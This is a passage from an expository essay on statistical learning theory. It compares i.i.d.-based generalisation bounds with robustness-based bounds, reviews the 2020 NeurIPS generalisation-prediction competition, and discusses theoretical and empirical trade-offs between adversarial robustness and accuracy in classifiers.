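The proof uses the difference g = h_all − h_in. Both hypotheses fit the training data, so g is zero there. On the new data h_all is correct, so g is the error of h_in, and by the definition of D the average of g² there is at most D²‖g‖². The difference g must also be perpendicular to h_in. Otherwise, adding or subtracting a small multiple of g would turn h_in into a smaller hypothesis that still fits the training data. By Pythagoras's theorem, ‖g‖² is then equal to ‖h_all‖² − ‖h_in‖².

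In one example, the only training point is x = (1, 0), with label 1. The shortest w that fits it is (1, 0). The new input, (0.866, 0.5), also has length 1 and label 1, but points 30 degrees away from x.

- The only hypotheses of norm 1 that are zero at the training input are (0, 1) and (0, −1). They take the values 0.5 and −0.5 at the new input, so D² = 0.25.
- Fitting both points requires w = (1, 0.268), which has a squared norm of 1.0718, an increase of 0.0718.
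- The bound is 0.25 × 0.0718 = 0.018.

The hypothesis h_in predicts 0.866 for the new point, so its squared error is (1 − 0.866)² = 0.018. The bound is exact here, as it always is in this setting for a single new point outside the span of the training inputs.

Now suppose that the data are i.i.d., that all inputs have length at most R, and that some hypothesis of norm B fits every possible data point. A new point then has the same distribution as an extra training point, so the expected loss after m training points is at most R² times the expected increase in the squared norm of the smallest fitting hypothesis from m points to m + 1. The sum of these increases from m = 1 to n is at most B², because the norm of the smallest fitting hypothesis never exceeds B. Therefore, the expected loss is at most R²B²/n for at least one training-set size up to n.

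Raginsky and Recht treat support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin, in a similar way. Suppose all inputs have length at most 1 and a boundary through the origin separates the classes with a margin of 0.1. If each point is left out in turn and the machine is trained on the rest, it misclassifies at most 100 of the left-out points. With 2,000 points, the leave-one-out error is therefore at most 5%, however the data arose. Only the step from this figure to the risk requires the i.i.d. assumption. Raginsky and Recht acknowledge that some standard results, including PAC-Bayes bounds, can't be separated from probability so easily.

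### Can anyone verify the i.i.d. assumption?

Raginsky and Recht argue for this order because they think i.i.d. assumptions "cannot be verified even in principle". Ten tosses that alternate perfectly between heads and tails look suspicious, but ten independent tosses of a fair coin produce that sequence with probability 1/1024, the same as any other sequence. A statistical test can make the assumption implausible but can't disprove it. Passing a test doesn't confirm the assumption either, since a source that has behaved like independent draws so far may later change.

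Höltgen and Williamson (2024) go further in *Which distribution were you sampled from?* and deny that a true distribution exists. They imagine a lender whose records contain three people with a high income and an otherwise excellent profile, two of whom defaulted. It would be odd to conclude that the true probability of default for this profile is 2/3. The figure could change completely if the records covered twenty years instead of ten.

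They replace the distribution with a finite population and count the ways to divide it into a training set and a remainder. If the population is at least twice as large as the training set, they prove that the proportion of divisions in which some candidate's error rates on the two parts differ by more than t is below

$$9\,\frac{(2m)^d}{d!}\,e^{-t^2 m/4}$$

where d is the VC dimension. For lines in the plane and t = 0.05, about 62,000 training points bring this proportion down to 5%. The theorem assumes nothing about where the data came from.

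Using the counting argument for prediction requires an assumption, however. Suppose that a population has ten points with label 0 followed by ten with label 1. Of the 184,756 ways to choose ten training points, only two put all the 0s on one side and all the 1s on the other, but training on the ten earliest points produces one of these two divisions. Counting shows that bad divisions are rare, but it doesn't show that the division between past and future is typical. A post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, *guarantee is another word for assumption* (2019), makes the general point that "a guarantee implies an assumption". A commenter there objects that counting arguments require no assumptions about how the data arose, which is true of the theorems but not of their use for prediction.

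The same objection applies to Raginsky and Recht's bound, because nobody knows the dissimilarity in advance either. In the 30-degree example, D² can be computed as soon as the new input arrives, but the increase in the norm depends on the new label. If the label were −1 instead of 1, D² would still be 0.25, but the squared error would rise from 0.018 to 3.48. Nobody can compute the whole bound until the label is known, and by then the error is known too. Raginsky and Recht accept that any claim about new data requires some assumption about what those data will be like.

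One such assumption is that a single w of length at most 1.1 fits all the data, old and new. The squared error at 30 degrees is then at most 0.25 × (1.21 − 1) = 0.0525, so the prediction of 0.866 is off by at most 0.23. Nobody can verify the limit on length beforehand, but a single observation can refute it. For example, a label of −1 at 30 degrees would require a w of length 3.86. No finite set of coin tosses can refute the i.i.d. assumption as conclusively. But the i.i.d. assumption gives a bound on the average error before any new input arrives, whereas D depends on which inputs arrive.

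## Does robustness around the training points imply accuracy on new data?

A hypothesis that predicts well on altered copies of the training points should also do well on new data that resemble those copies. Whether this is a guarantee depends on how much of the new data lies close to a training point. *Robustness and Generalization* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) turns this idea into a bound on the risk. The bound combines a limit on how much the loss can change near the training points with the i.i.d. assumption, which implies that most new data fall near them.

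### Robustness within cells

Before seeing any data, Xu and Mannor divide the space of all possible data points into K cells. A data point includes its label, so one cell might contain all tasty papayas within a small range of colour and softness. A learning method is (K, ε(S))-robust if, for every training set S, the loss of the learned hypothesis h_S at a training point differs by at most ε(S) from its loss at any other point in the same cell:

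$$z_i \text{ and } z \text{ in the same cell} \;\Rightarrow\; \big|L(h_S, z_i) - L(h_S, z)\big| \le \varepsilon(S)$$

Unlike stability, this property doesn't involve retraining on a changed training set. The correct papaya rule has a loss of 0 everywhere, so its ε is 0. The lookup table has an ε of 1 if the training set contains a tasty papaya, because it labels that papaya correctly and practically every other papaya in the cell incorrectly.

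A perturbation test can establish the property for a classifier. Suppose the classifier's prediction stays the same when the features of any training point change by up to r. If each cell contains only one label and is at most r across, then the 0/1 loss is constant within every cell that contains a training point, so ε is 0.

If the training points are i.i.d. and all losses lie between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

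$$\big|\text{risk}(h_S) - \text{training error}\big| \;\le\; \varepsilon(S) + M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

For the proof, let p_k be the probability that a fresh draw falls in cell k, a_k the expected loss on a draw that does, and N_k the number of training points in the cell. The risk is the sum of p_k a_k over all cells.

1. Replace each probability p_k with the observed share N_k/m. The resulting sum of (N_k/m)a_k differs from the training error by at most ε(S), because every training loss is within ε(S) of all other losses in its cell.
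2. The replacement changes the sum by at most M times the total of |p_k − N_k/m| over all cells.
3. That total is twice the largest gap between probability and observed share for any group of cells. There are 2^K groups. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each and adding the probabilities shows that the total exceeds λ with probability at most 2^K exp(−mλ²/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for λ gives the square root.

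Only step 1 uses robustness, and only step 3 uses the i.i.d. assumption. Xu and Mannor also prove a similar result for data from a Markov chain, in which each data point depends on the one before.

With ε = 0, M = 1, K = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap is 0.14 at m = 1,000 training points and 0.45 at m = 100. At m = 2 it is 3.15, which is too large to be informative.

The theorem holds even if the original label is wrong for some altered points. Where the true label changes within a small region, the points with the other label belong to a different cell. If that cell contains training points, the classifier's mistakes there count towards the training error. If it contains none, step 3 limits its probability.

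### Too many cells

Smaller cells make ε smaller but K larger. Suppose a single feature and a numerical label both lie between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is a line with slope 0.5 whose predictions also stay in that range. Under absolute error, the loss changes by at most 1.5w within a square cell of width w. At m = 1,000, cells of width 0.1 give a bound of 0.15 + 0.38 = 0.53, cells of width 0.2 give 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, and cells of width 0.5 give 0.75 + 0.11 = 0.86.

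No choice of width helps much when there are many features. Dividing each of three features into tenths and separating two labels gives 2 × 10³ = 2,000 cells, so it takes about 2,800 training points to bring the square root below 1, and 1.1 million to bring it down to 0.05. Each additional feature multiplies these numbers by ten. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 colour values and ten classes, so cells of the standard width 8/255 would number 10 × 32^3072, a number with 4,625 digits. Even if a network passed the perturbation test at that radius on all 50,000 training images, the theorem would give no useful limit on its risk.

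Most of these cells contain no data. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, exploit this by counting the number T of cells that contain at least one training point. Their bound is

$$\text{risk} \le \text{training error} + \varepsilon(S) + \zeta\left((\sqrt2+1)\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(2K/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{2T\ln(2K/\delta)}{m}\right)$$

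where ζ is the largest loss of the learned hypothesis on any data point. K now appears only inside a logarithm. The proof rests on the fact that the probability of all empty cells together is 1 minus the probability of the occupied ones. A lower limit on the occupied cells therefore takes care of the empty ones, however many there are.

Dividing each of six features into ten intervals, with two possible labels, gives two million cells. The square root in Xu and Mannor's bound then falls below 1 only at about 2.8 million training points. If the data occupy just 30 of those cells, the corresponding term in the new bound falls below 1 at about 5,100 points.

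Kawaguchi and colleagues counted cells for standard image collections, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found far fewer occupied cells than cells in total. They conclude that their bound is much tighter in all the cases they tried, but this doesn't follow when K is small. In one experiment with about 60,000 training images, they first projected the images onto three random directions, which reduced K to 100, and fewer than 30 cells were occupied. With 30 occupied cells and δ = 0.05, the old term is 0.05 and the new one is 0.16.

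The logarithm ln(2K/δ) can also be large, at about 10,650 for CIFAR-10 with cells of width 8/255. Even if all the images of each class fell into a single cell, it would take about a million training images to bring the new term below 1.

### Averages instead of the worst cell

The term ε(S) causes a separate problem because it can raise the bound above 1 regardless of the amount of data. With the 0/1 loss, ε(S) is either 0 or 1, and it is 1 if even one cell contains a training point that the classifier gets right and another possible point that it gets wrong.

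Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, point out that when the classes overlap, this can happen even to the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest risk of all classifiers. They claim that it happens however the overlap is divided into cells, but it need not happen if the cells separate the labels, as in Xu and Mannor's own example. Suppose that one in ten papayas in some area tastes bad at random, and the best classifier calls them all tasty. If tasty and bad papayas have separate cells, the loss is 0 throughout the first cell and 1 throughout the second, so ε is 0. The objection does apply to cells that mix labels, and a grid chosen in advance will usually also have some cells that straddle the classifier's boundary.

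Than and colleagues replace the maximum over cells with an average, weighted by the number of training points in each cell. They offer versions with the worst change in loss within a cell, with the average change, and with simply the average loss, which makes the training error unnecessary. They computed all of them for 20 networks trained on ImageNet, using 10,000 cells centred on randomly chosen images. These are the results for the least and the most accurate network:

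| | ResNet18 V1 | Swin Transformer B V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual error rate | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Bound by Kawaguchi and colleagues | 1.53 | 1.35 |
| Worst change in each cell | 1.53 | 1.34 |
| Average change in each cell | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Average loss in each cell | 0.63 | 0.44 |

Averaging the worst changes hardly lowers the bounds, because a cell counts in full if it contains even one image that the network classifies correctly and one that it misclassifies. The bounds fall below 1 only when an average also replaces the worst case within each cell.

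Estimating those averages requires new data, however. Than and colleagues used the 50,000 labelled validation images, and for the Swin Transformer the average loss over cells was 0.163, almost the same as the validation error. The sampling term adds another 0.28, whereas Hoeffding's inequality, applied directly to the same images at the same confidence level, would add less than 0.01. This is a very indirect way to infer accuracy from robustness, but the comparison does show that the average change near the data is far more informative than the worst change.

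### The worst distribution near the training set

Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the hypothesis with the lowest worst-case risk over a set of distributions. The perturbed training loss is a worst-case risk of this kind. Start from the distribution that gives each training point a probability of 1/m. An adversary may move each point's share, or spread it out, anywhere within r of the point while keeping the label. The average loss on that share can't exceed the worst loss within r, and the adversary reaches this value by moving the whole share to the worst position. If $\mathcal{Q}_r$ is the set of all distributions that the adversary can produce, then

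$$\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}_r}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[L(h(x),y)\big] \;=\; \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \max_{\|\delta\|\le r} L\big(h(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)$$

The right-hand side is the perturbed training loss. If $p$ belongs to $\mathcal{Q}_r$, this loss is therefore certain to be an upper bound on the risk.

In the earlier case, where x is spread evenly between 0 and 4 and the label steps from 1 to 2 at x = 2, the line through (1, 1) and (3, 2) has a perturbed training loss of 0.01 at r = 0.2. This is well below its risk of 1/12, because p reaches much further than 0.2 from the training points. The smallest sufficient radius is r = 1, since half of all draws then lie within r of x = 1 and have label 1, and the other half lie within r of x = 3 and have label 2. At this radius the perturbed training loss is 0.5² = 0.25, which is above the risk.

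Those two training points were unusually well placed. Two random draws from this p have the same label half the time, and then no radius is large enough, because no training point has the other label. More data don't make an exact match likely. The probability that exactly 500 of 1,000 draws have label 1 is only 2.5%.

An approximate match gives a slightly weaker bound. If the adversary's moves can reproduce all but a share η of p's probability, the risk is at most the perturbed training loss plus ηM. Xu and Mannor's theorem can be read this way, with each point's cell as its perturbation set. The unmatched share η is then half the total in step 2 of the proof, so this argument halves their square-root term.

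The required radius grows quickly with the number of features. In the maximum norm, m training points can cover at most a volume of m(2r)^d in a space with d features. If p is uniform over the unit cube, covering the whole cube takes a radius of at least

$$r \ge \tfrac12\, m^{-1/d}$$

With 1,000 training points, the required radius is 0.0005 for one feature, 0.05 for three and 0.25 for ten. Real data such as photographs are far from uniform, so they require a smaller radius, but the ball of radius 8/255 around a photograph still contains nothing that looks like a different photograph.

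Some standard learning methods minimise the worst-case loss over shifted training points. Xu and Mannor mention support vector machines and the lasso, which is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The size of the penalty corresponds to the size of the allowed shifts.

Vicinal risk replaces the worst case with an average. It surrounds each training point with a cloud of probability, called its vicinity, and takes the expected loss over all the clouds, usually with the original labels. If each cloud stays within r of its training point, the vicinal risk is the risk under one particular distribution in $\mathcal{Q}_r$, so it can't exceed the perturbed training loss. It equals the true risk if the clouds together reproduce p. In the two-point example, uniform clouds of radius 1 reproduce p and give a vicinal risk of 1/12, while clouds of radius 0.2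 give 0.003. A popular variant called mixup spreads the probability along straight lines between pairs of training points, so an image classifier, for example, also trains on blends of two images.

### The 2020 competition

Because the bounds are not very informative about large networks, some researchers have measured whether robustness around the training points predicts accuracy. Much of the evidence comes from a 2020 competition at the NeurIPS conference. *Methods and Analysis of The First Competition in Predicting Generalization of Deep Learning* (2021), the official report, says the motivation was that conventional learning theory doesn't satisfactorily explain why deep learning works. The competition page, CodaLab's *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020), lists a development phase from July and a final phase in late October, each with its own private data.

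*Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023) describes the competition's design. Entrants wrote a program that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number, meant to rank networks by their generalisation gap. The competition used 550 networks, divided into eight tasks. Each task contained similar networks trained on the same image collection with different hyperparameters, such as depth or learning rate. All had almost no training loss, so they could not be told apart by training error, and ranking them by generalisation gap was practically the same as ranking them by test accuracy. Entrants could use four tasks for development, and the other four decided the result.

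The score was conditional mutual information, on a scale from 0 to 100. It measures how much information the program's number adds about the generalisation gap beyond what the hyperparameters provide. A program that only recognised deep networks would score badly, even if deep networks generalised better.

The runners-up, Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam (2021), used only altered training images in *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*. Their program mirrored the images, changed their colours or brightness, cropped them, erased patches, or reduced them to outlines. The penalty was the change in the network's confidence if the predicted class stayed the same, and a fixed number if it changed. The fixed penalty was 12 for mirroring combined with stronger colours, 6 for mirroring alone, and 3 for outlines, on the reasoning that a failure on a mild alteration is a worse sign.

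They chose these numbers by trial, and the final version scored 41.8 during development but only 10.6 on the held-out tasks. The penalties had probably become too closely fitted to the development tasks, since the winning entry did about as well on both sets. The held-out tasks may still have been harder for this particular method.

The winners, Parth Natekar and Manik Sharma, averaged 22.9 on the held-out tasks. Their program also used perturbed training data. It combined the network's accuracy on blends of two training images from the same class with a measure of how tightly each class clusters inside the network.

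### Response curves

Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, extended the winners' test from one strength of blending to a whole range. They replaced x with (1 − α)x + αx′, where x′ is another training image, and recorded the network's accuracy as α rose from 0 to 0.5. They then summarised the curve with a "Gi-score", modelled on the Gini coefficient of income inequality. If t is the strength of the perturbation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and A(t) is the accuracy, their definition works out to

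$$\text{Gi} = 2\int_0^1 (1-t)\,\big(1-A(t)\big)\,dt$$

This score is a weighted average of the error rate, with the most weight on weak perturbations. If two networks both end at 50% accuracy, one that drops there immediately scores 0.50, while one that declines steadily from 100% scores 0.17. Schiff and colleagues found similar pairs among real networks, with almost the same accuracy at the strongest blend but clearly different generalisation gaps.

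Across the eight tasks, the Gi-score for blends within a class averaged 21.4, compared with 17.5 for accuracy at the strongest blend and 21.4 for the winning entry. Combining the Gi-score with accuracy at the strongest blend raised the average to 23.6. Results varied widely between tasks. The Gi-score alone reached 42 for networks trained on photographs of flowers but only 0.8 for VGG networks, a common design, trained on CIFAR-10. For those VGG networks, blending images from different classes inside the network worked better, at 7.9. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory to explain which version will work on which task. They also reported many versions after the competition had ended, so the best average somewhat overstates the method's performance.

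The same method was better at predicting performance on altered test images. Schiff and colleagues trained their own networks and tested them on images with random rotations, shifts or colour changes. The Gi-score, computed on training images altered in the same way, was the best of three predictors in 14 of 16 comparisons, with scores between 15 and 59. This is a more modest achievement because the training and test images undergo the same kind of change.

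### Distance to the nearest error

The theory suggests a more direct predictor, the input margin, which is the distance from a training image to the nearest point where the network's prediction changes. The image passes the perturbation test up to this radius. Mouton and colleagues used the gradient approximation to estimate each network's average margin over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images, and compared it with test accuracy.

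Kendall's rank correlation, the measure of agreement, is the share of pairs of networks that the margin puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. It averaged 0.24 over the eight tasks, so the margin put only about 62% of pairs in the right order. In two tasks the correlation was negative, so networks with larger margins tended to be slightly less accurate.

Mouton and colleagues suspected that the nearest errors lie in directions in which real images hardly vary, such as changes to the constant background pixels in collections of handwritten characters. They therefore restricted the search to the three to eight directions in which each collection's training images vary most. The average correlation rose to 0.66, which means that 83% of pairs were in the right order. When they added more directions in the two tasks they examined, the correlation fell back towards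 that of the ordinary margin. This fits the bound by Kawaguchi and colleagues, in which robustness matters only where there are data.

The restricted margin also fails in some cases. In one task its correlation was only 0.23, and Mouton and colleagues could not trace this to any particular hyperparameter. Among the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, margin and accuracy were clearly related both for networks with two convolutional layers and for those with six, but the relationship differed between the two groups, so one can't compare a shallow network with a deep one by margin alone.

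### Generated images in place of perturbed ones

In *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) predicted classifiers' test accuracy from their accuracy on synthetic images instead of perturbed ones. The synthetic images came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce new images that resemble its training set. The researchers trained the GAN on the same images as the classifiers. The GAN substitutes for p, so this method is closer to i.i.d. evaluation than to a perturbation test.

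The table compares the scores task by task. The column for response curves shows the combination with accuracy at the strongest blend.

| Networks and images | Winning entry | Augmentation penalties | Response curves | Restricted margins | GAN images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 53 | 0 | 39 | 63 |
| Network-in-Network, SVHN (house numbers) | 32 | 21 | 38 | 51 | 35 |
| Convolutional with batch normalisation, CINIC-10 | 32 | 58 | 34 | 21 | 53 |
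| Convolutional without it, CINIC-10 | 16 | 25 | 20 | 5 | 54 |
| Network-in-Network, flowers (held out) | 44 | – | 40 | 31 | – |
| Network-in-Network, pets (held out) | 13 | – | 13 | 13 | – |
| VGG, Fashion-MNIST (held out) | 9 | 14 | 10 | 14 | 30 |
| Network-in-Network, CIFAR-10 (held out) | 26 | 11 | 33 | 51 | 34 |

No method scores best on every task, and a method that does well on one task can be nearly useless on another. On the four held-out tasks, restricted margins average 27.0, response curves 24.2 and the winning entry 22.9. Mouton and colleagues list 23.6 for response curves, but that is the average over all eight tasks. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues tried GAN images on six tasks and beat the top three entries on four of them. They left out flowers and pets because those training sets were too small and uneven to train a GAN without much extra work.

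Small differences between the averages shouldn't count for much, because papers report different scores for the same entry. For the winning entry, Zhang, Gupta and colleagues report 25 on the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 22 on house numbers, while the other papers report 0 and 32. With the scores from Zhang, Gupta and colleagues, the winning entry's average over all eight tasks would be 23.4 instead of 21.4, almost the same as the average for the best combination by Schiff and colleagues.

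In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) give another reason for caution about scores computed from trained networks. They found that small changes in training, such as a different learning rate, can reverse the trend of a widely used measure while hardly affecting the network's performance. Their main examples are measures based on weight size and on PAC-Bayes bounds. They recommend that anyone proposing a new measure check it for this fragility. Perturbation scores need the same check, since a predictor that works for 550 networks from 2020 may fail for networks trained differently.

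### Consistency on unlabelled test images

The strongest correlations come from perturbing test images instead of training images. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, examined 150 ImageNet classifiers, from older convolutional networks to recent transformers. They rotated each validation image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and separately removed its colour. They then scored each image without using its label. If the predicted class changed, the score was 0. Otherwise it was the geometric mean of the network's confidence in the two predictions, so confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 would give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

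The average score was closely correlated with accuracy. For rotation, the correlation across the 150 networks was above 0.9, on a scale that stretches accuracies near 0% and 100%. For greyscale images, it was 0.87 or higher on the ImageNet validation set. Across 90 CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation for rotation was also above 0.9.

These figures look much better than those from the competition, but the competition's test is harder. The ImageNet classifiers range from weak to excellent, and some were trained on far more images than others. More training data tends to improve both accuracy and consistency, so the two correlate even if neither causes the other. The competition's score removes the influence of known hyperparameters and compares networks that are much more alike.

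Deng and colleagues compute their score on freshly drawn test images, so it also avoids the problem that networks fit their training images almost perfectly. The score comes close to i.i.d. evaluation without needing labels, so someone with many new photographs but no one to label them could use it to choose between existing networks. It is less reliable for networks designed to have the property being tested. Deng and colleagues warn that networks designed to be insensitive to rotation, for example, may not follow the same trend.

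## Why do the two assessments disagree?

Fresh test points are drawn from the whole data distribution p, but they rarely include the point near a given draw where the hypothesis does worst. A perturbation test on the training set searches for such points, but only near the m training points. A hypothesis can therefore be perfect by one assessment and almost always wrong by the other.

### Robust near the training points, wrong elsewhere

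Suppose data points have ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and there are 100 training points. If each feature may change by up to r = 0.1, the altered copies of one training point fill a box with sides of at most 0.2. Its volume is at most 0.2¹⁰, about a ten-millionth of the unit cube, so all 100 boxes together hold at most about 0.001% of the data. A hypothesis that is right inside the boxes and wrong everywhere else has a perturbed training loss of 0 but a risk of about 99.999%, so testing it on even one fresh data point would almost certainly reveal an error.

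No sensible learner would return that hypothesis, but a milder version is easy to produce by widening each entry of the papaya lookup table from a point to a box. The table then returns the stored label anywhere in the box and 0 outside all the boxes. With ten features, it passes the perturbation test as long as boxes with different labels don't overlap, but it still mislabels almost every new point with label 1.

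Trained networks show a weaker form of this disagreement. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2019) compares two networks that both classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly. One was trained adversarially and also classified every training image correctly under attack. It classified 87.3% of the unaltered test images correctly. The other, trained in the ordinary way, classified 95.2% of them correctly but failed on nearly all test images under attack.

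### Accurate on new draws, wrong after small changes

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple model of the opposite case. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other features, say 10,000 of them, are weak, each normally distributed with mean 0.03y and variance 1. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of all of them has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01. The sign of the average therefore matches y unless the average misses its mean by at least three standard deviations in the wrong direction.

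An attacker who may change each feature by 0.06 can shift every weak feature against the label, which moves the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y. The strong feature is ±1, so changing it by 0.06 can't flip its sign.

| Classifier | Correct on new draws | Correct after changes of up to 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the average weak feature | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% |

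The same conflict applies to every other classifier. After the attack, a point with label +1 and a correct strong feature looks exactly like an unaltered point with label −1 and an incorrect strong feature, so a classifier that gets the first right must get the second wrong. Correct strong features are 19 times as common as incorrect ones, so each percentage point of risk allows at most 19 percentage points of accuracy under attack. A classifier that is 99% accurate on new draws is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate is at most 76% accurate under attack. More data would not help, because the limit holds even for someone who knows p exactly.

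*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust risk into two parts. The first is the ordinary risk. The second, the boundary error, is the probability that a fresh draw is classified correctly but has a misclassified point within its perturbation set. The two assessments disagree because an ordinary test set estimates only the ordinary risk. For the average of the weak features, the ordinary risk is 0.1% and the boundary error is 99.7%. For the strong feature, they are 5% and 0.

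However, the model's label rule is questionable. After a typical attack, the features favour the opposite label by odds of about three million to one, so anyone who knew p would also relabel the point. It is therefore unclear whether the accurate classifier has made a mistake, unless the attack only corrupts the measurements, as in the thermometer example.

### Robustness can take more data

Even if an accurate and robust hypothesis exists, finding it may take many more training points than finding one that is merely accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two classes of normally distributed points. The classes have centres θ and −θ, where θ has d entries and length √d, and each feature has noise with a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4). The learner multiplies each training point by its label, averages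 the results to get w, and classifies a point x by the sign of w·x.

Suppose d = 10,000, the entries of θ are ±1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. With one training point, each entry of w is mostly noise. But when w is used to classify a new point, the 10,000 small signals add up to about 10,000, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only about 2,550, so the prediction is almost always right.

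An attacker who may change each feature by r lowers the margin by r times the sum of the absolute weights, as in the formula for linear classifiers. That sum counts noisy weights in full. It is about 40,700 here, so r = 0.25 removes about 10,200, which is slightly more than the whole signal. Additional training points average out the noise in w and reduce the damage:

| Training points | Typical risk | Typical robust risk, r = 0.25 |
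|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | about 50% |
| 2 | below 0.001% | about 7% |
| 4 | below 0.001% | about 0.03% |

With a million features and noise scaled to match, one training point still gives a risk of about 0.003%, but it takes about ten just to bring the robust risk down to 50%. The number of points needed grows with the square root of the number of features, so a hundred times as many features require ten times as many points.

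A better algorithm could not avoid this. Schmidt and colleagues prove that if the centre θ is random, every learning method has an expected robust risk of almost 1/2 or higher until the number of training points reaches the order of r²√d/log d.

But the result depends on the kind of data. In their second model, every feature is +1 or −1, and a classifier can undo any change smaller than 1 by rounding each feature to the nearer value. One training point is then enough for robustness too, although linear classifiers, which cannot round, still need many more. The pixels of MNIST digits are nearly all black or white, and adding a rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of digits it needed for robust training. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10, which has no such structure, may be too small to train a standard network robustly.

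### When robust training does harm

Minimising the perturbed training loss can raise the risk even if every altered point keeps its true label. Raghunathan and colleagues show this with a staircase-shaped rule that rounds x to the nearest whole number. Almost all inputs are whole numbers, and a training point may move slightly to either side. With 40 noisy training points, ordinary training fits a smooth curve that is nearly a straight line and about right at every whole number. Robust training has to fit a flat step around each training point, and the resulting curve predicts poorly elsewhere. With 25,000 points, the training set contains all the whole numbers, and robust training has the lower test error because it also gets the rare points in between right. If the true rule is a constant instead of a staircase, robust training helps at every sample size because the robust rule is then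 also simple.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), by the same authors, analyses linear hypotheses. The learner chooses the smallest weight vector w that fits the data exactly. In a small example of this kind, the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃ and the only training point is (1, 0, 0), with label 1.

- The smallest fit is w = (1, 0, 0), so the error on a new point is x₃.
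- Now add the altered copy (1.5, −0.5, −0.5), whose true label is also 1. The smallest w that fits both points is (1, 0.5, 0.5). Its predictions correctly ignore changes in this direction, but the error on a new point is now 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃.
- If the features are independent with mean 0, and x₂ has variance 10 and x₃ variance 1, the risk rises from 1 to (10 + 1)/4 = 2.75.

The additional label was correct, but it did harm because the learner split the correction evenly between x₂ and x₃, even though a wrong weight on x₂ is ten times as harmful as one on x₃.

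Unlabelled data reveal those variances. Robust self-training first learns an ordinary hypothesis, uses it to label new inputs, and then trains robustly on both the original and the newly labelled data. In the example, with unlimited unlabelled data, this means finding the w that fits both labelled points and otherwise stays as close as possible to the first hypothesis's predictions. That w is (1, 1/11, 10/11), and its risk is 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in linear regression without label noise, the resulting hypothesis never has a higher risk than the ordinary one it starts from.

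On CIFAR-10, they used 500,000 unlabelled photographs for self-training:

| Training | Correct on unaltered test images | Correct under attack (8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra photographs improved both scores of the adversarially trained network, but they also helped ordinary training. Compared with ordinary training on the same data, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 7.9 percentage points without the extra photographs and by 4.6 with them, so the conflict shrank but did not disappear. There was no conflict for rotations and shifts, where training on the worst of ten random changes raised ordinary accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%.

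With few training points, robust training can raise the robust risk, the quantity it is meant to reduce. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) prove this in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* for attacks aimed at the informative part of the input. Suppose there are 50 training points, one feature equals 6y, and the other 999 features contain only standard normal noise. The attacker may change the informative feature by up to 4.5, which is too little to reverse its sign.

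The learner finds the linear classifier with the widest margin. The informative feature puts each training point 6 units from the boundary. Because there are so many noise features and so few points, some combination of noise also separates the classes, with a margin of about 4.4 units. The learner weights the informative feature and this noise combination in the ratio 6 to 4.4. Robust training moves every training point 4.5 units closer to the boundary along the informative feature, so the ratio becomes 1.5 to 4.4. The classifier then relies mostly on noise, and its robust risk is about 30%, compared with about 2% after ordinary training.

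Clarysse and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs of water birds and land birds, where the attacker could brighten or darken the bird. Adversarial training raised the error under attack with fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it with more. With 20 images, adversarial training made the network change its predictions slightly less often under attack, but the network made so many more mistakes on unaltered images that the total error rose. Small subsets of CIFAR-10, attacked with black squares of 2 × 2 pixels, gave similar results. These attacks hide part of the object, so the findings may not carry over to faint noise spread across the whole image.

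### A simple class that defeats robust training

A finite VC dimension guarantees that ERM succeeds on the ordinary risk with enough data. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that minimising the perturbed training loss has no such guarantee, even when the VC dimension is 1.

The construction starts with 3m points, all labelled +1 and so far apart that their perturbation sets don't overlap. For every choice of m of these points, there is one hypothesis that assigns +1 everywhere except at m inputs, one close to each chosen point. No two hypotheses share an exception, so no two inputs can receive all four combinations of labels, and the VC dimension is therefore at most 1. Every hypothesis labels all 3m points correctly, so they all score the same on the i.i.d. assessment.

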